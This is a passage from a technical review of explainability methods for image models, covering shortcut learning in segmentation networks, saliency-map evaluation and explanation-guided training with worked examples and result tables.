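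Grad-CAM's small advantage may come partly from how its heatmaps were presented. They lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. However, everyone could see the original images above the heatmaps.

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that it may suit audits where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Its failure in the randomisation test is a strong reason not to use it for such audits.

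The measures were also poor guides to how well people did. With LIME, people's estimates of accuracy were worse for classes with better insertion scores. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were better for classes in which more of the heatmap lay inside the object's box. These associations are based on only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could have produced them.

The experiment had no group that saw the images without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped at all. The classifier was a standard ResNet-50, which classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If the test images were typical, a participant who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. The average participant in each of the three groups was wrong more often than that.

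## Finding what a segmentation model relies on

Most of the heatmap methods discussed so far explain classifiers. A segmentation model's mask shows how the model labelled each pixel, but not the evidence for those labels, which can lie well outside the mask. *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) suggests that one reason researchers have done so little to explain masks may be that a mask already marks the object, which makes a heatmap seem unnecessary.

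A convolutional network computes each pixel's label from a surrounding region of the image, called the pixel's receptive field. One layer of 3 by 3 filters gives a region of 3 by 3 pixels, and five layers give 11 by 11. Segmentation networks usually also halve the resolution several times. If the five-layer network does this after each of its first four layers, one cell of the coarsest grid depends on 78 by 78 pixels, and the network uses that grid to label pixels at full resolution. In a vision transformer, every patch of the image can influence every other. This is how a tube elsewhere in the chest can affect a pneumothorax mask.

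### Calipers in fetal ultrasound

*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a segmentation model can learn to outline an organ well when some mark is present and fail to find the organ when the mark is missing. A chest drain can lead a classifier to the label "pneumothorax", but it doesn't provide the outline of a collapsed lung, so a segmentation model that relied on drains might be expected to draw nonsense. The paper notes that this argument only covers false positives, not organs the model misses.

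Their first case is ultrasound from the third trimester of pregnancy. Once sonographers have found the right view, they freeze the image, add text and place calipers, which are markers for measuring the distance between two points. Stored images therefore often contain text and calipers that are absent during live scanning, when software might highlight the organs for the sonographer.

Lin and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 80% of 3,775 stored images. They tested it on another 10%, first as stored and then with the marks removed by inpainting. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical masks score 100%.

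They also used 110 recordings of real examinations, in which the sonographer froze the image and then marked it. The first and last frames show the same anatomy, so a model that didn't rely on the marks would produce nearly the same mask for both.

| View | Dice with marks | Dice with marks removed | Agreement between first and last frames | The same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% | 98.4% |
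| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Femur | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% | 97.0% |

Inpainting can damage an image, so the first test alone might overstate the reliance on marks. The recordings don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. The average drops were only 2 to 6 points, but the spread between images of the head grew from 5.1 to 8.2 points, so the drop was much larger for some images than for others.

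The remedy was to retrain the network on images without the marks, which made its masks much more stable (last column). The masks could still be inaccurate, because the network could draw the same wrong outline in both frames.

### A border made of zeros

The second shortcut comes from both the network's design and the way people take photographs. A filter centred on a pixel at the edge of an image also covers positions outside the image. Zero-padding fills those positions with zeros so that the mask comes out the same size as the image. In a row of skin pixels that all have a brightness of 9, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels gives 9 in the interior but (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6 at the edge. Each further layer spreads this difference further inwards, so the network can detect how close a pixel is to the border. Without padding, it would treat identical patches the same way wherever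 they were.

This is a problem in the ISIC photographs because skin lesions are usually near the centre, so pixels with a trace of the padding are almost always background. A network can learn to label those pixels as background regardless of what they show.

To show this, Lin and colleagues trained one network on whole ISIC images and another on randomly chosen quarters of them, in which lesions often touch the edge. When tested on quarters, the first network tended to leave out the parts of a lesion near the border, and its Dice score fell with distance from the centre. The second network's score stayed roughly level, so random cropping during training removes the problem. Filling the margin with reflected pixels instead of zeros would probably help less, because reflections also form a recognisable pattern.

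The decline towards the border suggests that the first network relied on position. But the quarters also show enlarged and cut-off lesions, which were rare in that network's training data. To isolate the effect of zero padding, researchers would need to train networks on the same photographs with different kinds of padding.

One reviewer of the paper called both shortcuts self-evident. In reply, Lin and colleagues cited a survey in which fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping. They also pointed to published examples of other models missing lesions at the border. A benchmark with centred test images won't reveal this failure, but photographs that patients take with their phones might. Lin and colleagues left open whether vision transformers have the same weakness. Transformers need no padding, but they take each patch's position as input, which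 could support the same shortcut.

### Cars, sidewalks and bicycles

Calipers and padding aren't part of the scene. In everyday photographs, the surroundings of an object often contain real information about it. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured how much a segmentation network depended on them. They removed one object at a time, inpainted the gap and compared the masks of everything else before and after. For a class $c_i$ and a removed object $c_j$, they computed

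$$AR(c_i, c_j) = \frac{\text{images in which removing } c_j \text{ changes the IoU of } c_i \text{ by at least } \alpha}{\text{images that contain both}}.$$

Removing a car changed the road's mask in 21% of images and the sidewalk's in 22%. In one example, the network marked a sidewalk where there was none. For most pairs of classes, removing one barely changed the other's mask. This suggests that traces of the inpainting didn't cause the changes, since they would have affected the masks of all classes.

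The same weakness appeared in unedited photographs. The network's IoU for roads was 0.86 in images with cars and 0.68 in images without them. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. Scenes without cars may also be harder for other reasons. When Shetty and colleagues added images with objects removed to the training set, the IoU in scenes without cars rose to 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for sidewalks. In scenes with cars, it stayed at 0.86 for roads and fell to 0.65 for sidewalks. Reliance on cars seems to explain part of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. The choice of objects to remove also mattered. Choosing them at random lowered average IoU over all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because inpainting large objects such as beds and mountains spoiled the images. Favouring classes that the network already segmented well instead raised the average to 0.385.

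The network dates from 2018, but the 2026 bird experiment by Achara and colleagues shows that backgrounds can still mislead segmentation networks.

Object removal only tests objects that somebody has annotated. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, search for the relevant surroundings instead. They choose a region $R$, usually an object, and replace everything outside it with a plain colour. An optimiser then restores as little of the surroundings as it can while bringing the network's confidence inside $R$ back to its original level:

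$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \max\big(f_i(x) - f_i(x_M),\, 0\big).$$

Here $f_i$ is the class score at pixel $i$, $x$ is the original image and $x_M$ is the image with the object and the restored surroundings $M$. The first term keeps $M$ small, and the second penalises any loss of confidence. If the object alone is enough to maintain the confidence, $M$ is empty.

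Hoyer and colleagues checked the method on artificial images in which one digit always appeared with a particular texture in either the upper or the lower half of the background. More than 90% of the map's total fell in the correct half. For three gradient methods, the figure was about 50%, which is chance.

On street scenes, bicycles made up 22% of the map's total for riders that the network labelled correctly, but only 10% for riders it mistook for pedestrians. Some of that difference may be because fewer bicycles were in view. In a better comparison, within a single photograph, the network labelled a cyclist's legs "rider" and the upper body "person", and the bicycle was important only for the legs. In another photograph, the network mistook a cow on a road for a horse, but labelled it correctly when the surroundings were removed.

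### When context becomes a shortcut

A rider is a person on a bicycle or motorbike, so a network that ignored the vehicle would have trouble telling riders from pedestrians. Hasany and colleagues use an artificial dataset in which an object's surroundings matter even more. Each image contains several items of clothing, and the network has to outline only the three that form a triangle. It can't label an item from that item alone, because the label depends on where the others are.

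Calipers are also good evidence in stored images, perhaps better than a blurred organ. They count as a shortcut because they are absent during live scanning, where people would use the model. So whether context is useful or a shortcut depends on whether it will still accompany the object when the model is used, and on what happens when it is missing or misleading. Shetty and colleagues want a model that uses context when it is available but still finds an object without it; a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a road even when it is empty.

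Removing a plant changed the mask of its pot in 50% of images, often because the network relabelled the pot as a rubbish bin. Shetty and colleagues call this dependence reasonable and harmless because an empty pot looks like a bin, but it is harmless only if nobody needs the model to find empty pots. A heatmap could show that the plant mattered, but not whether the dependence is harmless.

### Choosing what to explain

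A classifier produces one score per class, while a segmentation model produces one per class for every pixel. To explain a mask, a researcher first has to reduce these scores to a single number. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the mean probability of class $c$ over a chosen region $M$:

$$s_c(x, M) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} p_c(x)_i.$$

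The region to average over can be one pixel, one object or every pixel of a class. The predicted mask is the obvious choice when the model has found the object, but a missed object has no mask. Missed objects are the main danger in both of Lin and colleagues' cases, so both need an annotated region. The region also has to stay fixed when the image changes. Otherwise, the model would appear more confident if its mask shrank to a few confident pixels.

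Other methods add up raw scores instead of averaging probabilities. Dividing by the number of pixels doesn't change the pattern of a gradient heatmap, but using probabilities instead of raw scores does change it. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ with respect to the raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for an uncertain pixel at 0.6 and about 0.01 for a confident one at 0.99. A gradient heatmap of the mean probability therefore mostly reflects the uncertain pixels, which tend to lie along the object's edge.

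### Gradient maps

*Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) introduces Seg-Grad-CAM, which applies Grad-CAM to the sum of a class's raw scores over a chosen set of pixels $M$. At the coarsest layer, the heatmap can reveal context the model uses. *Gastro-Intestinal Tract Segmentation Using an Explainable 3D Unet* (2023) recounts that the method marked trees as evidence for "sky" in street scenes.

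At the last layer, the same method may reveal nothing. In many segmentation networks, the final step multiplies each feature map $A^k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results at each pixel. The gradient is then $w_k$ at every pixel inside $M$ and zero outside, so averaging over all $Z$ cells gives the weight $w_k|M|/Z$. The heatmap becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{|M|}{Z}\, w_k A^k\Big) = \frac{|M|}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

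Apart from a constant term, the sum on the right is the class score from which the network computed the mask. The heatmap therefore resembles the mask no matter what evidence the network used.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the final decoder feature maps of a network that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel). It uses the predicted mask as the region to explain, and claims this ensures that the heatmap highlights areas that contributed to the mask rather than background artefacts. But the choice of region only determines which outputs the heatmap explains, and the inputs that influenced those outputs could still be anywhere in the image. If the network ends in the simple step above, a heatmap that covers only the polyp is no evidence that the network ignored the background.

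Seg-Grad-CAM has another weakness at the coarser layers. It gives each feature map a single weight, so a map that responds to cars will highlight every car in the street, even if the user asked about only one. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, correct this much as HiResCAM does for classifiers, by keeping track of where the gradient was large:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big] \odot A^k\Big).$$

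Here $s$ is the sum of class scores over the region. The pooling step takes the mean or the maximum of the gradients in small windows, "Up" stretches the result back to the size of the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The method is the same as HiResCAM when each window is one cell, and the same as Grad-CAM when it uses mean pooling over a single window that covers the whole map.

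The paper justifies the change by arguing that the top left of an image is unlikely to affect a mask in the bottom right. This can't be taken for granted, because Shetty and colleagues found that removing even a small object could change masks far away. The method doesn't depend on the assumption, though, since a distant cell with a large gradient still appears in the heatmap. The evidence for the method is thin. Hasany and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those of RISE by eye on a few images and found that the two tended to agree. This agreement doesn't establish that either is faithful. They also report that the marked areas are often too small to reproduce the mask.

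### The smallest part that preserves the mask

MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", starts from that last requirement. It looks for a small part of the image from which the model can still draw the same mask:

1. Black out everything outside the predicted mask and run the model again.
2. If the Dice score between the new and the original mask is below 0.9, enlarge the visible area a little and repeat.
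3. Once the score is high enough, let an optimiser remove as much of the visible area as it can without losing the mask.

Unlike grid saliency, MiSuRe can remove parts of the object as well as its surroundings. Hasany and colleagues compared it with Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE on the triangle images, abdominal CT scans and everyday photographs from COCO. In each cell below, the first number is the Dice score between the original mask and the mask the model produces from the highlighted area alone. The second is the size of that area relative to the object. The results for Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE use the lower of the two thresholds tested for each.

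| Images | Seg-Grad-CAM | RISE | MiSuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 0.67, 27 times | 1.00, 26 times | 0.97, 0.63 times |
| CT scans (U-Net) | 0.43, 254 times | 0.94, 319 times | 0.80, 11 times |
| Everyday photographs | 0.69, 5.5 times | 0.88, 9.2 times | 0.81, 0.22 times |

For the photographs, MiSuRe reproduced most of the mask from an area about a fifth the size of the object, often along the object's outline. For the CT scans, it needed an area 11 times the size of the organ. Hasany and colleagues suggest that the model needs more context for organs because they resemble the tissue around them. Small objects also needed relatively more context than large ones.

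These sizes depend heavily on the settings. For the photographs, MiSuRe adjusted visibility on a grid of 224 by 224 cells. On a grid of 112 by 112, the Dice score was almost the same (0.808 instead of 0.810), but the area grew from about 0.2 to 1.6 times the object's size. On a fine grid, the optimiser can more easily find odd patterns of pixels that happen to trigger the right output. Hoyer and colleagues used grids of only 4 by 4 and 16 by 32 cells to avoid such patterns.

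The black fill may also help the model. As with cropped images, the edge of the black area reveals an outline, and in step 1 this is the outline the model is supposed to draw. This might account for some of the apparent reliance on outlines.

### Combining gradients with interventions

Sakib and colleagues combine a gradient map $A_g$, made in the style of Seg-XRes-CAM, with an intervention map $A_r$. To make the second map, they divide the image into a 14 by 14 grid, cover one cell at a time and record how far $s_c$ falls. They scale both maps to run from 0 to 1 and merge them:

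$$A_f = \alpha A_g \odot (1 + \beta A_r) + (1 - \alpha) A_r, \qquad \alpha = 0.65,\; \beta = 0.35.$$

The first term favours places where the maps agree, and the second keeps places that mattered when covered, even if their gradient scores were low. But these settings give the gradient more weight than the intervention. Suppose a cell on a rider's bicycle has a gradient score of 0.1 and an intervention score of 0.9, while a cell on the rider's shirt has the reverse scores. The bicycle cell gets a combined score of 0.40 and the shirt cell gets 0.64, although covering the bicycle cell had a much larger effect.

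The combined map beat the gradient map on a deletion test in all 17 runs, which covered two collections of everyday photographs and three networks. The intervention map alone did better still. This is expected because the deletion test, like the intervention map, covers pixels and measures the fall in $s_c$. The gradient map was the fastest to compute and changed least when the researchers slightly altered the image. Sakib and colleagues present the combined map as a compromise. They did not test the differences for statistical significance. Someone who has time to compute the intervention map and mainly wants to know what the model relies on has little reason to combine it with gradients.

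### Evidence outside the object

Overlap scores have the same fault for segmentation models as for classifiers. If a network labels a person "rider" mainly because of the bicycle, a faithful heatmap will mark the bicycle and get a lower score as a result.

The benchmark of Sakib and colleagues imposes the same penalty less obviously. It covers the 20% of pixels inside the object with the highest heatmap values and records the relative fall in $s_c$, called TDD. Doing the same outside the object gives ODD. They call the ratio $|\mathrm{ODD}|/|\mathrm{TDD}|$ leakage, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and lower is better.

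Suppose a network relies on calipers outside the organ, and its $s_c$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the tester covers the best pixels inside the organ, or to 0.3 when the tester covers the calipers instead. A heatmap that correctly ranks the calipers first among the outside pixels has a TDD of 0.33, an ODD of 0.67 and a leakage of 2. A heatmap that marks the same pixels inside the organ but empty background outside it has an ODD and leakage of 0, so the benchmark ranks it higher even though it misses the calipers.

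The measurements themselves are useful, because a large ODD shows that the model relies on something outside the object. Finding it should count in the heatmap's favour. A fairer score would compare ODD with the drop from covering a random area of the same size outside the object, and treat a larger ODD as a success. This score would not measure whether the model should rely on that area.

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2025) recognise in *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* that relevant pixels can belong to any class. They tested six CAM-type methods on a network that outlines buildings. One test removes the highlighted pixels and another keeps only those pixels. Neither test penalises a heatmap for marking a building's surroundings.

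In the first test, the share of building pixels the network found fell by 44.5 percentage points when the researchers removed the pixels Score-CAM highlighted, and by 7.9 points when they removed those Grad-CAM highlighted. But they applied the same threshold to every heatmap, so they may have removed a larger area for some methods than for others.

In the second test, no method came close to preserving the mask. The network's IoU fell from 0.89 to 0.27 with Score-CAM and to between 0.14 and 0.18 with the rest, mainly because it labelled 40% to 73% of the other pixels as buildings. The surroundings may have helped the network rule out buildings, or large blank areas may have been too unfamiliar, but this test doesn't show which.

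A third test in the framework examines context more directly by keeping both the highlighted pixels and the whole object, as outlined by either the predicted or the annotated mask. Because the object stays visible for every method, differences between methods come from the surroundings they marked. The test resembles grid saliency but has no penalty for size, so a heatmap that marked the entire image would score best.

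The published version, *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), describes IoU as the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the annotated mask, which would again penalise an explanation for highlighting context. But the reported figures measure the accuracy of the new mask that the network produces after the removal. Grad-CAM's 0.81 in the first test, for example, follows from the numbers of pixels that the network then labelled correctly and incorrectly. Anyone who adopts the framework should calculate IoU from the new mask, not as the paper describes it.

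### A short audit

A tester can also examine a mask without a heatmap, by altering the object's inside, its border and its surroundings in turn:

1. Choose a region and keep it fixed. Use the predicted mask to examine an object the model found, and an annotated mask for one it missed.
2. Record $s_c$ over the region and save the original mask.
3. Fill the inside with plausible background, but leave a narrow band along the border unchanged.
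4. Restore the image and blur only that band.
5. Restore it again and replace everything outside the object. If the mask changes, put the surroundings back and remove one item at a time.
6. After each edit, record the new $s_c$, the Dice score between the new and original masks, and any area that the model has newly marked elsewhere.

| Part altered | If the mask changes a lot | If it barely changes |
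|---|---|---|
| Inside | The model relies on the object's interior | The border or the surroundings are enough |
| Border | The model relies on the contour | The interior or the surroundings are enough to place the outline |
| Surroundings | The model relies on context | The object is enough by itself |

If the model still predicts the mask after the object's interior is removed, the tester should look closely at the result, because the model may be drawing an organ where none is visible. As with any removal test, the tester should fill the removed area in at least two ways and compare each edit with one of equal size elsewhere in the image.

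These edits would still miss the padding shortcut because they don't move the object. A tester can check for it by cropping the photograph so that the lesion is near the border but the same size in pixels, then seeing whether the mask moves with it. Real pairs of images, such as an ultrasound frame before and after marking, are a better test than any artificial fill when they are available.

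## Training a model so that its heatmap fits the annotation

Explanation-guided training tries to correct a classifier that relies on features such as chest tubes. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises the classifier when its heatmap marks the wrong part of the image. The classifier still outputs only a label, unlike a network trained directly on masks.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) argues for the method on the grounds that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, making the explanation match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too. However, the explanation may not remain faithful, because a network trained to produce a certain heatmap may learn to do so without changing what it relies on.

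### Adding the heatmap to the loss

For each training image $n$, Ross and colleagues set $A_{nd}$ to 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant to the label and to 0 otherwise. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, training minimises

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The second term grows when a slight change to an irrelevant pixel would change the predictions, and $\lambda$ is the weight on this term.

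The second term shrinks gradients at irrelevant pixels but does not enlarge them at relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this design because gradients can legitimately be small even at relevant pixels when the classifier is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

With two classes, the gradient inside the brackets equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores, where $p$ is the probability of one class. At $p = 0.5$ this gradient is zero, so an image the classifier is undecided about adds nothing to the penalty, however strongly the irrelevant pixels affect the scores. This may be partly why the original form worked poorly for Chang, Adam and Goldenberg in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021). They penalised the gradient of the correct class's raw score instead.

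Ross and colleagues tested their loss on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients in the squares raised accuracy to the same level.

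They also ran a removal test on a table that combined flower and tumour measurements. Without the flower measurements, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. After guided training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them, so the training had changed what the network relied on as well as its gradients.

The penalty strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose. If the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, the network that uses the shortcut will have the best validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equal in size. If $\lambda$ is much higher, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

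### What the losses reward

Most early tests used simple or artificial images. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared several losses on photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO. The total loss is $L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{loc}}$, where $L_{\text{loc}}$ depends on the heatmap. In the table, $M$ is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside, $A$ is the heatmap, and $\hat A$ is the heatmap divided by its largest absolute value. A plus sign means that only positive scores count.

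| Loss | Formula for $L_{\text{loc}}$ | Inside the region | Outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR* | $\sum (1-M)\,\hat A^2$ | No constraint | Penalises positive and negative scores |
| L1 | Mean of $\lvert M-\hat A^+\rvert$ | Rewards an equally high score at every pixel | Penalises positive scores |
| Energy | $-\sum M A^+ \big/ \sum A^+$ | Rewards a large share of the total, on any pixels | Penalises positive scores |

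RRR* extends the loss of Ross and colleagues to other heatmap methods. The Energy loss is the negative of the energy-based pointing game score, so minimising the loss maximises the score.

The lesion and tube example shows how the losses differ. Heatmap A puts 90% of its total on the 10 lesion pixels and 10% on the 5 tube pixels, and heatmap B puts 20% on the lesion and 80% on the tube. A third heatmap, C, puts its entire total on half of the lesion.

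| Loss (lower is better) | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Heatmap C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR* | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0 |
| L1 | 0.011 | 0.138 | 0.050 |
| Energy | −0.90 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

All three losses penalise B most, although B is the correct heatmap for a classifier that relies mainly on the tube. This is intended, since the aim is to change the classifier. L1 is lower for A than for C, even though A marks some of the tube and C marks none of it, because it requires a heatmap to fill the whole region. When the region is a box, L1 also rewards marking the background in the box's corners.

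The L1 and Energy losses ignore negative scores, so they don't penalise a background feature that counts against a class. If grass lowers a classifier's score for "waterbird", training on the "waterbird" heatmap can leave that reliance on grass in place.

### Loose boxes and few annotations

Rao and colleagues trained with bounding boxes because masks take more work to draw. They then used masks for a subset of the test images to check where the heatmap fell within each box. More of it fell on the object itself with the Energy loss than with L1. Enlarging the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% barely changed the Energy results but clearly worsened the L1 results.

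In Saab and colleagues' work, boxes were much worse than masks because the network had to label every pixel in the box as abnormal. The Energy loss only discourages the network from using pixels outside the box, so the network can still use any pixels inside it, including those that show spurious features. With a box around a pneumothorax, for example, the network can use any part of the tube that the box contains.

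This training needs boxes on only a few images. With 25 annotated photographs, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, the share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines the share of objects the classifier names with the share of its answers that are correct, fell by only 0.3 points. Annotating 10% of the images worked about as well as annotating all of them.

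Stronger guidance usually reduced accuracy more. Rao and colleagues trained each combination of network, heatmap method and loss with three values of $\lambda$. They then compared the saved versions that no other version beat on F1, energy share and IoU together. A few improved on both accuracy and localisation, including one that gained 7.2 points in energy share and 1.4 in F1, but better localisation generally came with lower accuracy.

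If guidance works, it should produce that trade-off. Bicycles often appear with people in both the training and test photographs, so a network that stops using people as evidence for bicycles loses something useful. Lower accuracy could also mean that the penalty has damaged the network, and results on ordinary test images can't show which explanation is right.

### Waterbirds on land

Waterbirds-100 can distinguish them. In its training and validation images, every landbird is on a land background and every waterbird is on water, but in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs. The worst-performing group was waterbirds on land.

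| Training | Naming the bird, worst group | Naming the bird, overall | Naming the background, worst group | Naming the background, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

The rise in accuracy on waterbirds on land, from 43.4% to 56.1%, is better evidence than any rise in the heatmap score that the network has changed what it relies on. The Energy loss optimises the heatmap score, so that score can improve even if the network makes the same predictions for the same reasons. To become more accurate on waterbirds on land, the network has to change its answers on images where the background suggests the wrong class.

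The second task, naming the background, further strengthens the evidence. Birds and backgrounds always match in training, so both tasks use the same training images and labels. They differ only in the region the loss favours, which is inside the box for birds and outside it for backgrounds. Without guidance, the network grouped 43.4% of the waterbirds on land with the waterbirds. Guiding it towards the bird raised that share to 56.1%, and guiding it towards the background lowered it to 37.2%. A general benefit from the extra loss, such as less overfitting, would not push the answers in opposite directions.

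The effect is still modest. There are only two possible answers, so 56.1% is close to chance, and the guided network must still rely heavily on backgrounds.

### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Other experiments found a much weaker connection between where the heatmap falls and how well the model performs on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected to confirm the connection. They first trained networks to tell one cross from two in artificial images, where the position of a small box indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in validation. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUROC of 0. Networks trained with either of two gradient penalties no longer relied on it, but their training was unstable and they never performed as well as the best alternatives.

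One alternative, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the network if its internal features differ between the shuffled and original images. The penalty applies to what the network computes rather than to a heatmap. Another alternative was to train only on the shuffled images. That network also generalised, but its heatmap still marked the box.

Across all the networks trained on the artificial images, those whose heatmaps overlapped more with the annotation tended to have higher AUROC. Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real medical images, in which disease correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the X-ray, and changed that correlation in the test set. The guided networks generalised better than ordinary ones, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how well their heatmaps matched the experts' masks.

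Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to part of the image. A hospital's scanner can leave a signature on every pixel, including those inside the mask, as in the breast MRI experiment of Won and colleagues. The heatmaps may also have misrepresented what the networks relied on, in which case their overlap with the mask would be a poor guide to reliance even if the cause were confined to part of the image.

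Chang and colleagues found in 2021 that the two measures can move in opposite directions. They used an easier version of the bird task, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background, and tested on images with only wrong backgrounds. They compared the heatmap penalty with training on edited images. One kind of edit removed the bird and inpainted the gap, and the loss penalised the network for still giving the bird's label. Overlap in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve between heatmap and bird, as a percentage.

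| Training | Overlap with the bird | Accuracy on wrong backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 76.1% |
| Moderate heatmap penalty | 55.0 | 77.6% |
| Strong heatmap penalty | 57.7 | 72.4% |
| Images with the bird removed | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| Removed birds, random backgrounds and heatmap penalty | 50.2 | 90.6% |

Of the five networks, the one trained with the strong penalty had the best heatmaps but the lowest accuracy, so heatmaps would be a poor basis for choosing between them. Removing birds from the training images barely changed the heatmaps but raised accuracy by 9.5 points.

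The heatmap penalty did better on a real problem, recognising animals in photographs from fixed cameras. At camera locations absent from the training data, it raised AUROC from 70.2 to 72.2, which was 0.3 points higher than the best single kind of edited image achieved. The 2-point gain is somewhat larger than the variation between runs, but the 0.3-point lead is well within it.

### When the mask leaves out useful evidence

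Guidance can also fail because the annotation is too narrow. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, from 2022, trained pneumothorax classifiers on X-rays from one source and tested them on four other sets, from different hospitals or older patients. When masks of the pneumothorax were the guide, ActDiff's AUROC was on average 6.9 points lower than with ordinary training, and the AUROC for the loss of Ross and colleagues was one to two points lower.

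To find out what the masks omitted, the researchers examined recordings of where experts had looked while labelling the X-rays. The experts looked over most of the lung area, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer part of both lungs matters most for this diagnosis. New masks covering that area raised ActDiff's average AUROC on the four test sets by 6.3 points. Enlarging the original masks raised it by only about 2 points, so the choice of area mattered more than its size. With the new masks and more training images, the guided classifiers beat ordinarily trained ones by an average of 1.35 points.

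These results measure generalisation to new patients, not reliance on chest tubes. Doctors in every hospital treat a pneumothorax with a tube, so the tube probably remained a useful clue in all four test sets. A classifier could therefore have scored lower because it had stopped using tubes. The wider masks may also have helped partly by letting the classifiers use more of the tube, which often runs along the edge of the lung. Robust AUROC would have helped to settle this, but the study reports only overall AUROC.

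### Consistent heatmaps for brain tumours

Some guidance losses need no annotation at all. Akter and colleagues, whose mixed results appeared at the start as a warning, used one that rewards consistency. If $T$ flips or crops an image $x$, and $g(x)$ is its Grad-CAM heatmap, then the heatmap of the altered image, $g(T(x))$, should match the altered heatmap of the original, $T(g(x))$. For image $i$ in a batch, the loss is

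$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two heatmaps and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The numerator rewards agreement between the two heatmaps of the same image. The denominator rewards heatmaps that differ from those of the other images in the batch. A compact spot is easier to tell apart from other heatmaps than a broad smear, which may be why this loss concentrates heatmaps even though it contains no information about where the tumours are.

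The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour, and the task was to name the type. Akter and colleagues split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test images. They used the experts' tumour masks only for scoring.

| Measure | Better | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
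|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

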